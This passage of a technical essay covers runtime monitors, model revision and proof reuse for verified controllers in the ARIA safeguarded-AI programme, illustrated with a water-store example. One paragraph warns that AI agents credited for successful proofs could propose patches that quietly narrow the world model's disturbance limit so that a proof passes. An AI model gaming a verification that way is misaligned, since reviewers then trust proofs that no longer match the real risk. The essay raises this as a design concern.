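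The monitor that calculates r can raise an alarm before the store becomes unsafe. For example, a disturbance of 2.5 at level 0 shows that the certificate's premise is false, so the monitor raises an alarm at once, even though the new level of 2.5 is well inside the store's range. A monitor that checked only the safety condition would miss this disturbance and raise an alarm only when the level went beyond 10, which is too late.

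### ModelPlex

It is easy to make mistakes when deriving alarm conditions by hand. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives them from the verified model with a theorem prover. Its running example is also a water tank. The controller chooses a flow f, the level x changes at that rate, and the controller chooses again after at most ε seconds. The tank holds at most m. The controller may drain up to 1 litre per second or fill at up to (m − x)/ε, a rate that cannot overfill the tank before the next decision.

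The monitor compares each sample with the previous one. If x is the earlier level, and x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ are the later level, the flow and the time between decisions, the new sample passes when:

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε

x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺

x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

The top line requires a flow the verified controller could have chosen. The middle line requires the level to have changed by exactly the amount this flow produces. The bottom line rules out negative levels and late decisions.

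Mitsch and Platzer derive these conditions from a proof attempt that they expect to fail. A theorem prover tries to show that the model can get from the earlier sample to the later one, whatever the two samples are. This is false in general, so the prover is left with statements it cannot prove. The monitor checks those statements with the actual readings, and if they hold, the proof is complete for that step of that run. The slow reasoning is done in advance, so during operation the monitor only evaluates a formula, which takes time proportional to the formula's length.

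By the main theorem, the latest sampled state is safe if the model has a safety proof, the system started in a state that the proof allows, and every sample so far has passed. This holds because each pass means that some run of the model leads from the previous sample to the current one. Joined together, these runs form a single run from the start to the present, and the safety proof covers all such runs. The model can be wrong about many other things as long as it could have produced this run.

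A corollary of the theorem is that the samples also satisfy the proof's invariant, the property the proof uses to show that the next permitted action is safe. The monitor therefore confirms at each step that the proof still applies to the next decision. This is more useful than the theorem itself, which may seem to prove little for a water tank, since the gauge already shows whether the tank has overflowed.

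The monitor has to sample every variable that the model changes, which here are the flow, the level and the time. Variables that matter neither to the model nor to safety, such as the water temperature, may change freely. Changes between samples are harder to handle, since the level could rise above m and fall again before the next reading. Mitsch and Platzer therefore have to assume a limit on how far the real system can deviate from the model. Without such a limit, they say, no method can guarantee safety.

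The model must also allow for ordinary imprecision. No real tank satisfies x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ exactly, so a monitor that checked for this would keep switching to the fallback controller. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add sensor error, clock drift and flow disturbance to the model. The monitor then checks whether some disturbance within the permitted limits could explain the readings. Allowing for these errors makes the controller more cautious. Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, the gauge shows 8 and the controller acts every second. The exact model allows an inflow of up to 2 litres per second. If the gauge can be wrong by 0.5 litres, the flow can be 25% higher than ordered and the clock can run 10% slow, the limit drops to about 1.1 litres per second.

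Mitsch and Platzer tried the method on five models that already had safety proofs: the water tank, a cruise control, a system that keeps cars to speed limits, the European Train Control System and a robot that avoids obstacles. The models have between 5 and 16 variables and constants, and their safety proofs take between 38 and 3,350 steps. The newer of two prototypes generates monitors fully automatically, with proofs that they are correct. These case studies show that software can derive monitors for models of this size, but they don't measure how often a real train would depart from its model. The theorem that guarantees automatic generation applies only to models whose differential equations have an explicit solution. The robot's equations have none, and a power grid's equations are unlikely to have one.

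Later work extended the method towards real machines. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) adapts it to systems whose sensors show only part of their true state. In *VeriPhy* (2018), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues extended the chain of proofs to the program that runs on the machine and tested the result on commercially available robots. These proofs leave open whether the model describes the physical environment faithfully, which the monitors check during operation. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies ModelPlex to a set of safety rules for self-driving cars.

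The most recent work addresses related problems, such as bugs in the monitor itself. NASA uses a language called Copilot to write monitors for experimental vehicles such as drones and rovers. According to *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026), trusting such a monitor requires evidence that its specification is right and that the compiled code implements it. The paper's tool, CopilotVerifier, proves that each compiled monitor implements its specification, but it cannot show that someone chose the right premise to monitor.

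### Bounds, probabilities and ranges

Data can contradict different kinds of premise in different ways. A hard bound, such as |w| ≤ 1, is the easiest to refute. A single disturbance of 1.3 is enough if the gauge and the pumps work properly. However, no number of readings can prove that disturbances never exceed 1. If 3,000 independent steps pass without a disturbance above 1, the operator can be 95% confident only that such disturbances occur in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 steps.

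Suppose the certificate instead assumes that a disturbance exceeds 1 in at most 1 in 1,000 steps on average. A single exceedance doesn't contradict this premise, but repeated exceedances are increasingly strong evidence against it. If exceedances are independent, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is at most about 9.5%, and the chance of three or more is at most about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 6,700. An operator who sees three in 100 steps has good reason to doubt the premise, but hasn't disproved it.

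The calculation depends heavily on exceedances being independent. If they came only with storms, each storm caused three in a row, and a storm began once in 3,000 steps on average, the long-run rate would still be 1 in 1,000. But the chance of three or more in 100 steps would be about 3%, some 200 times higher than if they were independent. The monitor would often flag the rate as wrong when the actual mistake is the assumption of independence. A certificate that relies on independence also needs a monitor that checks for it.

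When a model gives ranges without probabilities, observations that are each possible on their own can together refute it. Suppose the disturbance consists of a steady leak or inflow b, which is somewhere between −0.5 and 0.5, and a fluctuation of up to 0.5 in either direction. The modeller has no basis for saying which values of b are likely. A disturbance of 0.8 fits this model only if b is at least 0.3. A later disturbance of −0.4 fits only if b is at most 0.1, so no single value of b explains both.

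To detect this, the monitor has to keep track of which values of b are still possible. According to the research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a monitor's designer must decide what history the monitor keeps, which variables are observable, how to represent uncertainty and when the data are sufficient to establish a violation.

A more cautious modeller might allow b to change at every step. Both readings would then fit, and only a disturbance above 1 could refute the model. Data refute a model only if they rule out every possibility it allows, so a model that allows more possibilities is harder to refute. If the model gives a range of probabilities, such as an exceedance rate between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, the data must be improbable even at 1 in 1,000 to count against it.

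This is not necessarily a weakness. The grid dispatcher who planned for up to 500 megawatts of charging gets no alarm at 350 and needs none, because the reserve covers that load. In the store, the admission rule relies only on |w| ≤ 1, so the two readings that refute a steady b do not invalidate the certificate. An alarm about b would identify a real error in the model but would not be a reason to stop the controller. This is a practical argument for the 2024 wording. However, if a monitor with a very cautious model raises no alarm for a long time, that is weak evidence that the model is accurate, since almost any data would have passed.

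### When the alarm comes too late

Even a hard bound and a perfect gauge don't guarantee a timely alarm. Suppose the verifier again allows u = +2 at level 6, but the true disturbance is 2.5, so the level rises to 10.5. The monitor calculates r = 2.5 from this new level and correctly raises an alarm, but the store has already overflowed.

Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that their model monitor may detect a deviation only once the system is unsafe. They address this with a *prediction monitor*, an action check that allows for larger deviations than the verified model does. If it allows for disturbances of up to 2.5, it accepts an action only if |x + u| + 2.5 ≤ 10, so at level 6 it rejects +2 and accepts at most +1.5. If the network adds 1.5 and the disturbance is 1.8, the level reaches 9.3. The model monitor raises an alarm because 1.8 is above the verified model's limit of 1, but the level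 is still in range. The backup controller then takes over and brings the level to at most 9.3 − 3 + 2.5 = 8.8.

The early warning comes from the gap between the two limits. If the developer replaced 1 with 2.5 everywhere, the store would be just as safe against a disturbance of 1.8, but nobody would learn that something had changed. In both cases, the network's target levels must be within 7.5 of the middle, where the original rule allowed 9.

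Someone still has to choose the larger limit. A disturbance of 4 would take the store from a planned level of 7.5 to 11.5 without any warning. The developer also cannot raise the limit indefinitely, because the backup controller moves the level by only 3 units per step. If disturbances larger than 3 kept coming from the same direction, they would eventually push the store out of its range, whatever the admission rule. Model monitors are most useful for faults that develop gradually. If a leak grows by 0.1 units per step, the monitor raises an alarm soon after the leak exceeds 1, about 20 steps before the leak exceeds what the backup controller can offset.

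### Errors that leave the data unchanged

Other errors never trigger an alarm. Suppose the gauge always shows 1 unit less than the true level. Both readings contain the same error, so it cancels out when the monitor subtracts one from the other. r still equals w, and every step agrees with the model. Yet when the gauge shows 9.5, the true level is 10.5 and the store has overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer include sensor error in their model, so the controller leaves a margin. If the true error is larger than that margin, the gauge's readings won't show it, but a second gauge of a different design would.

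Checking incoming data can also miss a wrong safety limit. If the wall has corroded and will give way at 8, the level still follows x + u + w until the wall breaks. The checks can also miss faults in equipment that rarely runs. If the backup pump has seized, the fault doesn't show in any reading until an action check fails and the store needs the pump. The grid battery that lasted ten minutes instead of an hour was a similar case, because its ageing would show only when it discharged.

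More data of the same kind cannot help in such cases. If two world models assign the same probability to every series of readings the monitor could receive, no statistical test can distinguish them. Bengio and colleagues' theories about harm and recorded harm also cannot be distinguished this way as long as the recording equipment works.

The best remedy is to go through the list of premises before deployment and mark those that no available reading could contradict. Engineers can then add a sensor, inspect the wall, or test the backup pump every week while the level is near the middle, when a failure would do no harm. They can also prove that the system is safe whether or not a premise is true. If the controller keeps the level within 8, it doesn't matter for safety whether the wall would hold at 10. These measures only cover premises that someone has put on the list.

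### False alarms

For probabilistic premises, the alarm rule has to balance false alarms against missed violations. The table gives the chance of an alarm in a block of 100 independent steps when exceedances occur at the permitted rate of 1 in 1,000 and when they occur ten times as often.

| Exceedances needed for an alarm | Chance at the permitted rate | Chance at ten times the rate |
|---|---|---|
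| 1 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 2 | 0.46% | 26% |
| 3 | 0.015% | 8% |

Even the rule that requires three produces false alarms when it is applied repeatedly. At one step per minute, a year contains 5,256 blocks of 100 steps, and the chance of at least one false alarm is about 55%. An operator who monitors 200 such premises can expect about 158 false alarms a year, or three a week. If each alarm hands control to the backup controller, performance will suffer and staff will soon be tempted to switch the monitor off. The rule also has a 92% chance of missing a tenfold increase in any given block, and needs about 1,260 steps on average to detect one.

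A running score does better on both counts. It starts at 1. Each exceedance multiplies it by 10, because exceedances are ten times as likely at the higher rate. Each ordinary step multiplies it by about 0.991, because ordinary steps are slightly less likely at that rate. If the premise is true, the score doesn't grow on average, so the share-price argument that Bengio and colleagues apply to their theories also applies here. It shows that the chance of the score ever reaching 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however often the operator checks it. If the rate is ten times too high from the start, the score reaches 1,000 after roughly 490 steps, or about eight hours.

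With this method, detection time grows slowly as the number of monitored premises increases. To keep the combined chance of a false alarm at 1 in 1,000 for 200 premises, the operator can raise the threshold for each to 200,000. Detection then takes about 870 steps instead of 490.

A long quiet period causes more trouble, because the score shrinks while the premise holds. After a month of normal operation, the score is so close to zero that it would take weeks to reach the threshold once a fault began. The operator can start an additional score every day and divide the permitted chance of a false alarm among them. For one premise, with 365 new scores and a total chance of 1 in 1,000, each score has to reach 365,000. That takes about 910 steps, or 15 hours, from the first new score after the fault begins. Storms remain a problem, because the argument requires the chance of an exceedance to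 stay below 1 in 1,000 at every step, whatever has happened before. A premise with separate rates for storms and calm weather would solve this if the monitor has weather data.

The certificate does not specify how many false alarms are tolerable or how large an increase the monitor should detect. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes using test results to calibrate thresholds that the formal model alone cannot supply. Tests can measure how often a threshold produces false alarms under the tested conditions, but the operator still has to decide how many to accept in exchange for an earlier warning.

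## Revising the world model and proving safety again

After an alarm, the backup controller can keep the store in range while engineers find out what has changed. Before the network takes over again, the engineers have to correct the world model and show that the store is safe under the corrected version.

### What ARIA provides for change

Dalrymple planned to keep world models, safety specifications, neural networks and proofs in a version control system. Software teams use such systems to record who changed each line of a program and why, and to restore earlier versions. Under the 2024 thesis, AI models would propose changes as patches, and people would review all of them.

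Some patches would come from AI models that extract equations from scientific papers, or physical parameters from spreadsheets and engineering drawings. Others would come from AI models that work from measurements of the system in operation and help with Bayesian updating, which means recalculating how plausible each value of a parameter is given new data. One application Dalrymple considered was keeping models of the electricity network up to date as households install solar panels. Such a model would need constant revision even if nothing had gone wrong.

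In its February 2025 call, ARIA also asked for an interface for updating models and specifications "in light of counterexamples or shortfalls". A counterexample is a specific case in which a safety claim fails, such as a level, an action and a disturbance that together make the store overflow. The software was to produce a counterexample or an informative error message whenever a verification failed.

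Ammann adds in the 2026 thesis that the database holding the models could refuse a change unless a proof accompanied it. The database would check constraints incrementally, so adding a fact would not require checking everything again. It would also store certificates with the world models they certify, retrieve counterexamples when a certificate fails, and feed both into the AI agents' next search.

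Requiring a proof is especially useful when two people change the model at once. Suppose one engineer raises the limit on the disturbance from 1 to 2.5, and another lowers the backup pump's output from 3 units per step to 2 for maintenance. Each change is safe on its own. From the edge of the range, x = 10, the backup controller brings the level to at most 10 − 3 + 2.5 = 9.5 with only the first change, and to at most 10 − 2 + 1 = 9 with only the second. With both changes, the level could reach 10 − 2 + 2.5 = 10.5, which is outside the range. Ordinary version control would merge the two changes without a warning, because they affect different lines of text. Ammann wants merges to work on the model's structure instead of its text, and to identify the constraint that a conflict violates.

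Requiring proofs ensures that the theorems in the database follow from their premises, but not that the premises are true, so a bad estimate of the limit could enter the database with a valid proof.

Ammann describes incremental checking for new facts, which cannot make an old theorem false. A revision, however, usually withdraws a fact. The old theorems remain true, but some no longer apply to the current model. The database can find those only if it records which certificates rely on which premises.

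### From alarm to redeployment

These parts can be combined into a procedure for responding to an alarm, though neither Dalrymple nor Ammann does so. Suppose a new factory near the store draws up to 1.5 units of cooling water in some steps and returns up to 1.5 units in others. Added to the ordinary disturbances of up to 1, this gives a total of up to 2.5. The table follows the case from the alarm until the network is back in control. The procedure needs the steps marked "Reconstruction", but ARIA's documents leave them out.

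| Step | In the store | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The monitor raises an alarm and the backup controller takes over. | The readings imply a disturbance of 1.8, above the limit of 1. | ARIA names both parts, but the rule connecting them is a reconstruction. |
| 2. Engineers find the premise that failed. | They test the gauge and the pumps, then discover the factory. | Reconstruction |
| 3. An AI model or an engineer proposes a patch. | The patch raises the limit from 1 to 2.5. | ARIA |
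| 4. People review the patch. | They confirm that the factory's pipe can carry at most 1.5 units per step. | ARIA |
| 5. The database lists every certificate that relies on the old premise. | The admission rule and the proof of recovery both assume a limit of 1. | Reconstruction |
| 6. AI agents search for new certificates and learn from failed attempts. | The admission rule changes, but the backup controller stays the same. | ARIA |
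| 7. The proof checker accepts a certificate, and the database stores it with the revised model. | From level 10, the backup controller brings the level to at most 9.5. | ARIA |
| 8. Stakeholders decide whether to deploy the revised system. | They weigh the tighter admission rule against leaving the backup controller in charge. | ARIA asks for a decision on each new deployment, but applying it to revisions is a reconstruction. |
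| 9. The operator installs the new admission rule and alarm limits, and the network resumes control. | The alarm limit rises from 1 to 2.5. | Reconstruction |

If the search finds no certificate, the engineers have to try a different controller or leave the backup controller in charge.

The diagnosis in step 2 determines what kind of patch to write. *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes three reasons why software may violate its requirements after release. The program may not do what its specification demands, the environment may differ from what the developers assumed, or the requirements may not capture what people need. In the store, the first could be a bug in the verifier, the second the new factory, and the third a safety limit of 10 when the wall would give way at 8. Only the factory calls for a new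 limit on the disturbance. But a faulty pump could have caused the same alarm, so an AI model that works only from the readings could easily patch the wrong premise.

The new limit also can't come from the readings, because the next disturbance may be larger than any measured so far. The figure of 2.5 comes from the size of the factory's pipe.

### Which proofs survive a revision

The amount of work in step 6 depends on the kind of revision. A *parameter revision* replaces a single number, such as the 1 in 1,000 chance that a power station fails in a given hour. A *range revision* changes the ends of a range, for example by raising the limit on the disturbance from 1 to 2.5. A *structural revision* changes the model's variables or the equations that connect them.

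The rule for old proofs follows from the guarantee, which has to hold for every environment in the set I. Suppose a revision replaces I with a new set I′ but keeps the same controller, specification and risk limit p.

- If I′ lies inside I, the guarantee survives, because a statement that is true of every environment in a set is also true of every environment in any part of it. The engineers only have to prove that I′ really does lie inside I.
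- If I′ includes environments outside I, the old proof still covers the ones that both sets share, but the engineers have to extend it to the others.
- If the state variables change, the old proof does not carry over directly, because it is about states that the new model describes differently.

The grid dispatcher's 700 megawatts of reserve covered the loss of a 400-megawatt station and a charging load of 0 to 300 megawatts. If new data narrow the load to 0 to 250 megawatts, the old certificate still holds, although the dispatcher now pays for 50 megawatts more than safety requires. If the range moves to 50 to 350 megawatts, only loads above 300 need a new proof. That proof is impossible with the current reserve, because losing the station at a load of 350 requires 750 megawatts.

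The dispatcher then has to buy more reserve, which changes the system that the certificate describes. The old proof was about a system with 700 megawatts, so the engineers need a new proof for the whole range, not only for the added part. That proof takes one line of arithmetic for the dispatcher, but with a neural controller the engineers could lose a lot of earlier proof work, because retraining the network to handle the new environments also invalidates the proof for the old ones.

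Revising a parameter can require a new safety proof even when the revision seems to lower the risk. Suppose better records show that the station fails in 1 in 2,000 hours instead of 1 in 1,000. If the old model contains only the figure of 1 in 1,000, the new set of worlds lies outside the old one, and somebody has to prove that rarer failures cannot increase the risk. The guarantee would have survived if the modeller had entered a range from 0 to 1 in 1,000. A proof that covers a range stays valid through more revisions, although the range also makes the controller more cautious.

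Engineers can sometimes reuse a safety proof even after a structural revision. Capucci and Myers (2026) prove a rule for doing so in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*. The rule requires a map that assigns each state of the new model a state of the old one and is consistent with how both models change at each step. If the old model has a safety proof, the new model then stays within the states that the map sends to safe states of the old model.

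Suppose the engineers add the water's temperature to the model of the store. If the temperature has no effect on the level, the map can ignore it, and every step of the new model corresponds to a step of the old one, so the old proof still applies. But if ice halves the output of the backup pump, the same level and disturbance lead to different next levels on warm and cold days. A map that ignores the temperature then no longer works, and the old proof doesn't carry over. With disturbances of up to 2.5, the level could rise from 10 to 10 − 1.5 + 2.5 = 11 on a cold day, so the old conclusion is false.

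### The store with a larger limit

The store is simple enough to prove safe for many disturbance limits at once. If the limit is b, the verifier allows an action when |x + u| + b ≤ 10. From the edge of the range, the backup controller brings the level to at most 10 − 3 + b, which is in range if b ≤ 3. One proof therefore covers every limit from 0 to 3, and the engineers only have to insert the current value into the admission rule.

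With b = 2.5, the verifier allows an action only if |x + u| ≤ 7.5, down from 9 under the old rule. The backup controller still works, since it brings the level from 10 to at most 9.5, but recovery is much slower. Under the old limit, the level took at worst 5 steps to get from the edge to within 1 of the middle. Now, in the worst case, it moves only half a unit per step and takes 15 steps to get within 2.5.

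There is also less room for early warnings. Mitsch and Platzer's prediction monitor allows for larger disturbances than the verified model does. When the model's limit was 1, the monitor could allow for disturbances of up to 3, the most the backup controller can offset. With a limit of 2.5, that margin shrinks from 2 units to 0.5.

If the factory's pipe could carry 2.5 units per step, the limit would rise to 3.5, and the backup controller could let the level rise from 10 to 10.5. No smaller range of levels would be safe under this controller either. From any level m of at least 3, the level can rise to m + 0.5 in one step. From a level below 3, the controller aims for the middle, but the disturbance can still push the level to 3.5. If disturbances of 3.5 kept pushing the level up, a store that started at the middle would overflow on the 15th step. A taller tank would only delay the overflow,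 by two steps for every extra unit of height.

The engineers need a backup controller that can move at least 3.5 units per step. If it can move 4 units, it brings the level from 10 to at most 9.5, and the verifier can allow actions with |x + u| ≤ 6.5. If the pump cannot move more than 3 units, software cannot solve the problem, and the operator has to restrict the factory's flow.

At the original flow of up to 1.5 units, a structural revision would give better results than a larger limit. Suppose the factory announces its flow f before each step. The next level is then x + u + f + w, where w is again at most 1 in either direction, and the verifier can allow any action with |x + u + f| ≤ 9. The network has as much choice of action as it had before, because it can offset the announced flow. However, the engineers have to write a new proof, with the added premise that the factory's announcements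 are correct.

### Why checking is cheaper than searching

In the store, a certificate for the backup controller can be a number m and the claim that once the level is within m of the middle, it stays there. To check m = 10 for b = 2.5, the proof checker calculates 10 − 3 + 2.5 and compares the result with 10. Finding m requires a search.

When b = 3.5, every candidate fails, so a search that tried one number after another would never end. The short argument about m + 0.5 shows this without a search, but such arguments are rarely available for complicated systems. A checker can quickly confirm that a certificate is good, but there is usually no quick way to confirm that none exists. The operator therefore needs to set a time limit for the search.

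Checking becomes harder when the certificate is a neural network. Ammann wants to train such networks for systems too complicated for anyone to write a certificate by hand. Confirming that one is valid means proving something about its output in infinitely many states. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes the dominant method for exact proofs of this kind, called *branch and bound*. It suits networks made of units that pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. The verifier first calculates a rough lower bound on the output. If the bound is too low to prove the claim, the verifier picks one unit and considers positive and negative inputs to it separately, which makes the calculation more precise. A network with n such units can require 2ⁿ cases in the worst case, so the choice of units matters a great deal.

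In their small worked example, the verifier has to prove that a network's output plus 14 is never negative when both inputs are between 0 and 1. Its first lower bound on this sum is −7, which is too low to prove the claim. After four splits, the verifier has five cases, and the bound in each is high enough. It has calculated nine bounds, one for the whole problem and two after each split. A checker that received the list of the five final cases would have to calculate only five. The difference can be much greater for a large network, because a search also tries many useless splits. Checking therefore has this advantage only if the certificate contains the list of cases as well as the network.

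### Faster re-verification

IVAN, a tool by Ugare and colleagues, reuses such lists when a network changes. Developers often round a network's weights to save memory, or fine-tune it to correct mistakes. Verifiers normally start from scratch after each change, even though the old and new networks behave alike on most inputs. IVAN starts from the splits that worked last time and drops the ones that contributed little. In the worked example, this reduces the number of bounds from nine to three.

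On image classifiers, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast on average as a verifier that started from scratch. On networks for ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, it was 3.8 times as fast, and the largest speedup in any test was 43 times. At these average rates, a ten-hour verification would take about 4.2 or 2.6 hours. That is useful for planned updates but too slow for an operator waiting for an alarm to clear. The method also requires the old and new networks to have the same architecture, and it deals with a changed network, whereas an alarm leads to a changed world model. The splits refer only to the network's units, so an old list of splits might also speed up a proof for a wider range of inputs, but this would need testing.

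Much larger gains are possible for parameter revisions. Calinescu and colleagues divide the problem into a specification S of the software, assumptions D about its surroundings, and requirements R, which must follow from S and D together. During operation, a monitor updates the numbers in D and a verification tool checks whether R still follows. If it doesn't, the system looks for a different S.

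Their example is a medical service that analyses patients' data and raises an alarm if the result is worrying. The probability that an analysis leads to a failed alarm must be at most 0.5%. A successful analysis triggers an alarm 12% of the time. If the alarm service fails with probability x and the analysis service with probability y, the risk is

(1 − y) × 0.12 × x

At first, x is 4% and y is 0.15%, so the risk is 0.48% and the requirement holds. If monitoring raises the estimate of x to 4.5%, the risk becomes 0.54%, and the system has to find a more reliable alarm service from another provider.

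Filieri, Ghezzi and Tamburrelli (2011), in *Run-Time Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking*, argue that ordinary verification tools are unsuitable for use during operation as they stand. They instead calculate the formula in advance and leave the uncertain numbers as symbols. When a number changes, the system only has to insert the new value, which here takes a few multiplications. The proof for the store is similar because it covers every limit b from 0 to 3 in advance.

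A formula can also give the highest risk over a range of values. If x is between 3% and 5% and y is between 0% and 0.2%, the risk is highest, at 0.6%, when x is 5% and y is zero. The formula also shows which numbers need the most careful monitoring. A change of one percentage point in x affects the risk about 25 times as much as the same change in y. *Supporting Self-adaptation via Quantitative Verification and Sensitivity Analysis at Run Time*, by Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi, combines this kind of sensitivity analysis with verification during operation.

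In the medical example, the risk goes up when the analysis service becomes more reliable, because more analyses then lead to an alarm, which can fail. A separate requirement covers failures of any service, including the analysis. Reducing failures in one component can therefore increase some kinds of risk, which is why the revision of the power station's failure rate to 1 in 2,000 needed a proof.

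Calinescu and colleagues report that verification during operation had acceptable overheads for small and medium-sized systems, but that larger ones need faster algorithms. Later work speeds up the calculation of the formula itself. *Efficient Parametric Model Checking Using Domain Knowledge* (2018) calculates formulas in advance for common patterns of software components and combines them into a formula for the whole system. This was several orders of magnitude faster than other methods of the time on two common kinds of software architecture. *Fast Parametric Model Checking with Applications to Software Performability Analysis* (Fang, Calinescu and colleagues, 2023) divides a model into fragments automatically. Faster calculation matters most after a structural revision, because the old formula no longer applies and the tool has to calculate a new one.

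All these formulas describe Markov chains, models in which a system moves between a finite number of states with given probabilities. A power grid has quantities that vary continuously, and its controller might be a neural network with millions of weights. The gains are large for simple models whose numbers change, but modest for neural networks. None of these measurements covers the case ARIA has in mind, a neural controller that needs a new proof after a change to a detailed physical model.

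### Confining a change to one component

Engineers can also save work by reusing proofs that a revision doesn't affect. A national grid contains thousands of components, and a change to one battery should not require new proofs about all the others. In 2024 Dalrymple listed as an open question whether researchers could build a safety proof for a whole system from proofs about its parts.

Assume-guarantee reasoning is an established method for this. Each component has an *assumption* about what it receives from its surroundings and a *guarantee* about what it supplies to them. Capucci and Myers, whose work ARIA funded, describe it for components with a state s, an input i, an update rule u that gives the next state, and an output v(s) that depends only on the state. Let φ be the condition that the state is safe, α the assumption and γ the guarantee. The engineers have to prove two things about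 each component:

φ(s) and α(i) imply φ(u(s, i))

φ(s) implies γ(v(s))

The first line means if the state is safe and the input meets the assumption, the next state is also safe. The second means the output meets the guarantee whenever the state is safe. In the store, φ is |x| ≤ 10, the input is the disturbance w, and the assumption is |w| ≤ 1. The output is the level, and the guarantee is that it stays within 10 of the middle.

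The engineers then check the connections. The components' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside world, must imply each component's assumption. The components' guarantees must also imply the guarantee for the whole system. Capucci and Myers prove that the combined system is safe if each component passes its own test and the connections pass these checks.

This isn't circular even when two components rely on each other, because an output depends only on the current state. If all the components are in safe states now, their current outputs meet their guarantees. All the inputs then meet the assumptions, so every component is in a safe state at the next step.

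Suppose all the store's disturbances come from a pumping station, which guarantees that they never exceed 1, and a treatment plant downstream relies on the store's level staying within 10 of the middle. If the engineers replace the store's network, they only have to prove the store safe again. If the pumping station can now guarantee only a limit of 2.5, its connection to the store fails the check, because a limit of 2.5 does not imply the limit of 1 that the store's proof assumes. The engineers then have to prove the store safe under the new limit, which they can do with the tighter admission rule. The store's guarantee does not change, so the treatment plant's proof remains valid.

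If the engineers could guarantee only that the level stayed within 11, the treatment plant would also need a new proof, and perhaps the components beyond it would too. The number of components that need new proofs after a change therefore depends on how much margin each one has. If the store could only just guarantee what the treatment plant needed under today's disturbances, every small change would mean a new proof for the plant as well.

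Capucci and Myers find something similar for systems that change continuously and return to a resting point after a disturbance. Engineers use a Lyapunov function to prove this behaviour. The function measures how far the system is from rest and decreases as the system settles. The method allows each component and each connection some slack, which adds up when engineers combine them. If the total is too large, the proof no longer shows that the combined system settles, even though each component does.

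The paper provides the mathematics and leaves practical tools to future work. It does not measure how much time the method would save on a real grid. Assume-guarantee reasoning works only if the assumptions cover every way components affect each other. If the pumping station and the store's backup pump share a power supply, one power failure can both cause a large disturbance and disable the backup pump. A model that connects them only through the flow of water omits this possibility.

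### Who approves a revision

Dalrymple wants people to review every patch because all the proofs depend on the model. In Calinescu and colleagues' medical service, the software updates the failure rates, repeats the verification and changes providers without human approval. People made the important decisions earlier, when they chose the structure of the model and the method for updating its numbers. Much of the disagreement is about whether people should review each revision or the rule for making them.

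How long a review can take depends on how long the backup controller can keep the store's level in range. Suppose each time step lasts one minute. If disturbances stay at or below 3, the backup controller can hold the level in range indefinitely, so reviewers can take a week if the operator accepts a week of poor performance. If disturbances can reach 3.5, a store that starts at the middle is guaranteed to stay in range for only 14 minutes. Nobody can responsibly review a change to a world model in that time, so the operator needs an emergency measure, such as a valve that shuts off the factory's pipe. Designers can calculate these times before deployment and choose a stronger backup pump if people would have too little time to respond.

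Routine patches raise a different problem because there could be too many for people to review carefully. If AI models proposed 200 patches a day and each took half an hour to review, reviewing them would take 100 hours, or the full working day of about 13 people. Tired reviewers would probably approve many patches after a quick look. Ammann wants a small team to be able to supervise a much larger group of AI agents, with an interface that directs people's attention where it is most needed. She doesn't repeat the requirement that people review every patch.

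One way to decide where people are most needed is to separate patches that widen a range from patches that narrow it. With the same controller and specification, a wider range cannot make an unsafe action pass the check, because the verifier has to allow for more possibilities, but a narrower range can. Suppose the AI agents fail to find a certificate for a limit of 3.5. The easiest way for them to produce a valid proof is to propose a patch that lowers the limit to 3. The proof checker would accept the result, because it checks only whether the proof follows from the model. If the agents get credit for successful proofs and also write the patches, they have a reason to propose such changes every time a proof fails.

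An operator could therefore let widening patches take effect immediately and have people review them afterwards, while narrowing patches wait for approval. ARIA's documents do not make this distinction. In the store, a disturbance of 1.8 could automatically raise the limit to 3, the largest value the existing proof covers. The verifier would then allow actions with |x + u| ≤ 7, and the network could stay in control while engineers looked for the cause.

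Automatic widening has drawbacks too. Anyone who could falsify the gauge readings could restrict the network without a review. At a limit of 3, the backup controller can only hold the level at 10 in the worst case and can't bring it back towards the middle. People would also still have to review structural revisions, since a model with different variables is neither wider nor narrower than the old one.

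The stakeholders' decision on each new deployment raises the same problem, because Dalrymple does not define what counts as new. If every revision counts, the stakeholders have to meet after every alarm, but if none does, many small patches could add up to a system very different from the one they approved. They could instead approve a range of revisions in advance. For the store, one decision could cover every limit up to 3, and the operator would need a new decision for a higher limit or a new backup controller.

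## Whether the combined design gives a guarantee about the real world

The store's operator now has a certified controller, a model monitor, a backup controller and a procedure for revising the model. The operator needs six premises to conclude that the real store will stay in range. ARIA's documents support some of these premises but do not combine them into one argument.

| Premise | Kind | Support in ARIA's documents |
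|---|---|---|
| 1. The proof is valid in the world model. | Mathematical | The proof checker confirms it. |
| 2. Every departure from the model that matters for safety shows in the data. | Empirical | ARIA asks for monitoring, without an argument that it would catch every such departure. |
| 3. The departure shows in time for the backup controller to act. | Empirical, although engineers can calculate the time once they have a limit on the departure | None |
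| 4. The backup controller keeps the system safe in the meantime. | Mathematical inside a model, empirical outside it | Dalrymple outlines a proof by induction, which holds in the model. |
| 5. The revised model is right. | Empirical | People review patches, which is a procedure and not an argument. |
| 6. The new proof arrives before the backup controller ceases to suffice. | Partly mathematical (how long the backup lasts), partly practical (how long the proof takes) | Ammann wants fast proof search and checking but sets no deadline. |

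The first premise covers the time when the world model is right, and the other five cover each departure from it. If the operator wants at most 1 in 10,000 departures to end in harm and divides this allowance equally among the five, each may fail in at most 1 in 50,000 departures. Neither version of the thesis gives a failure rate for any of the five.

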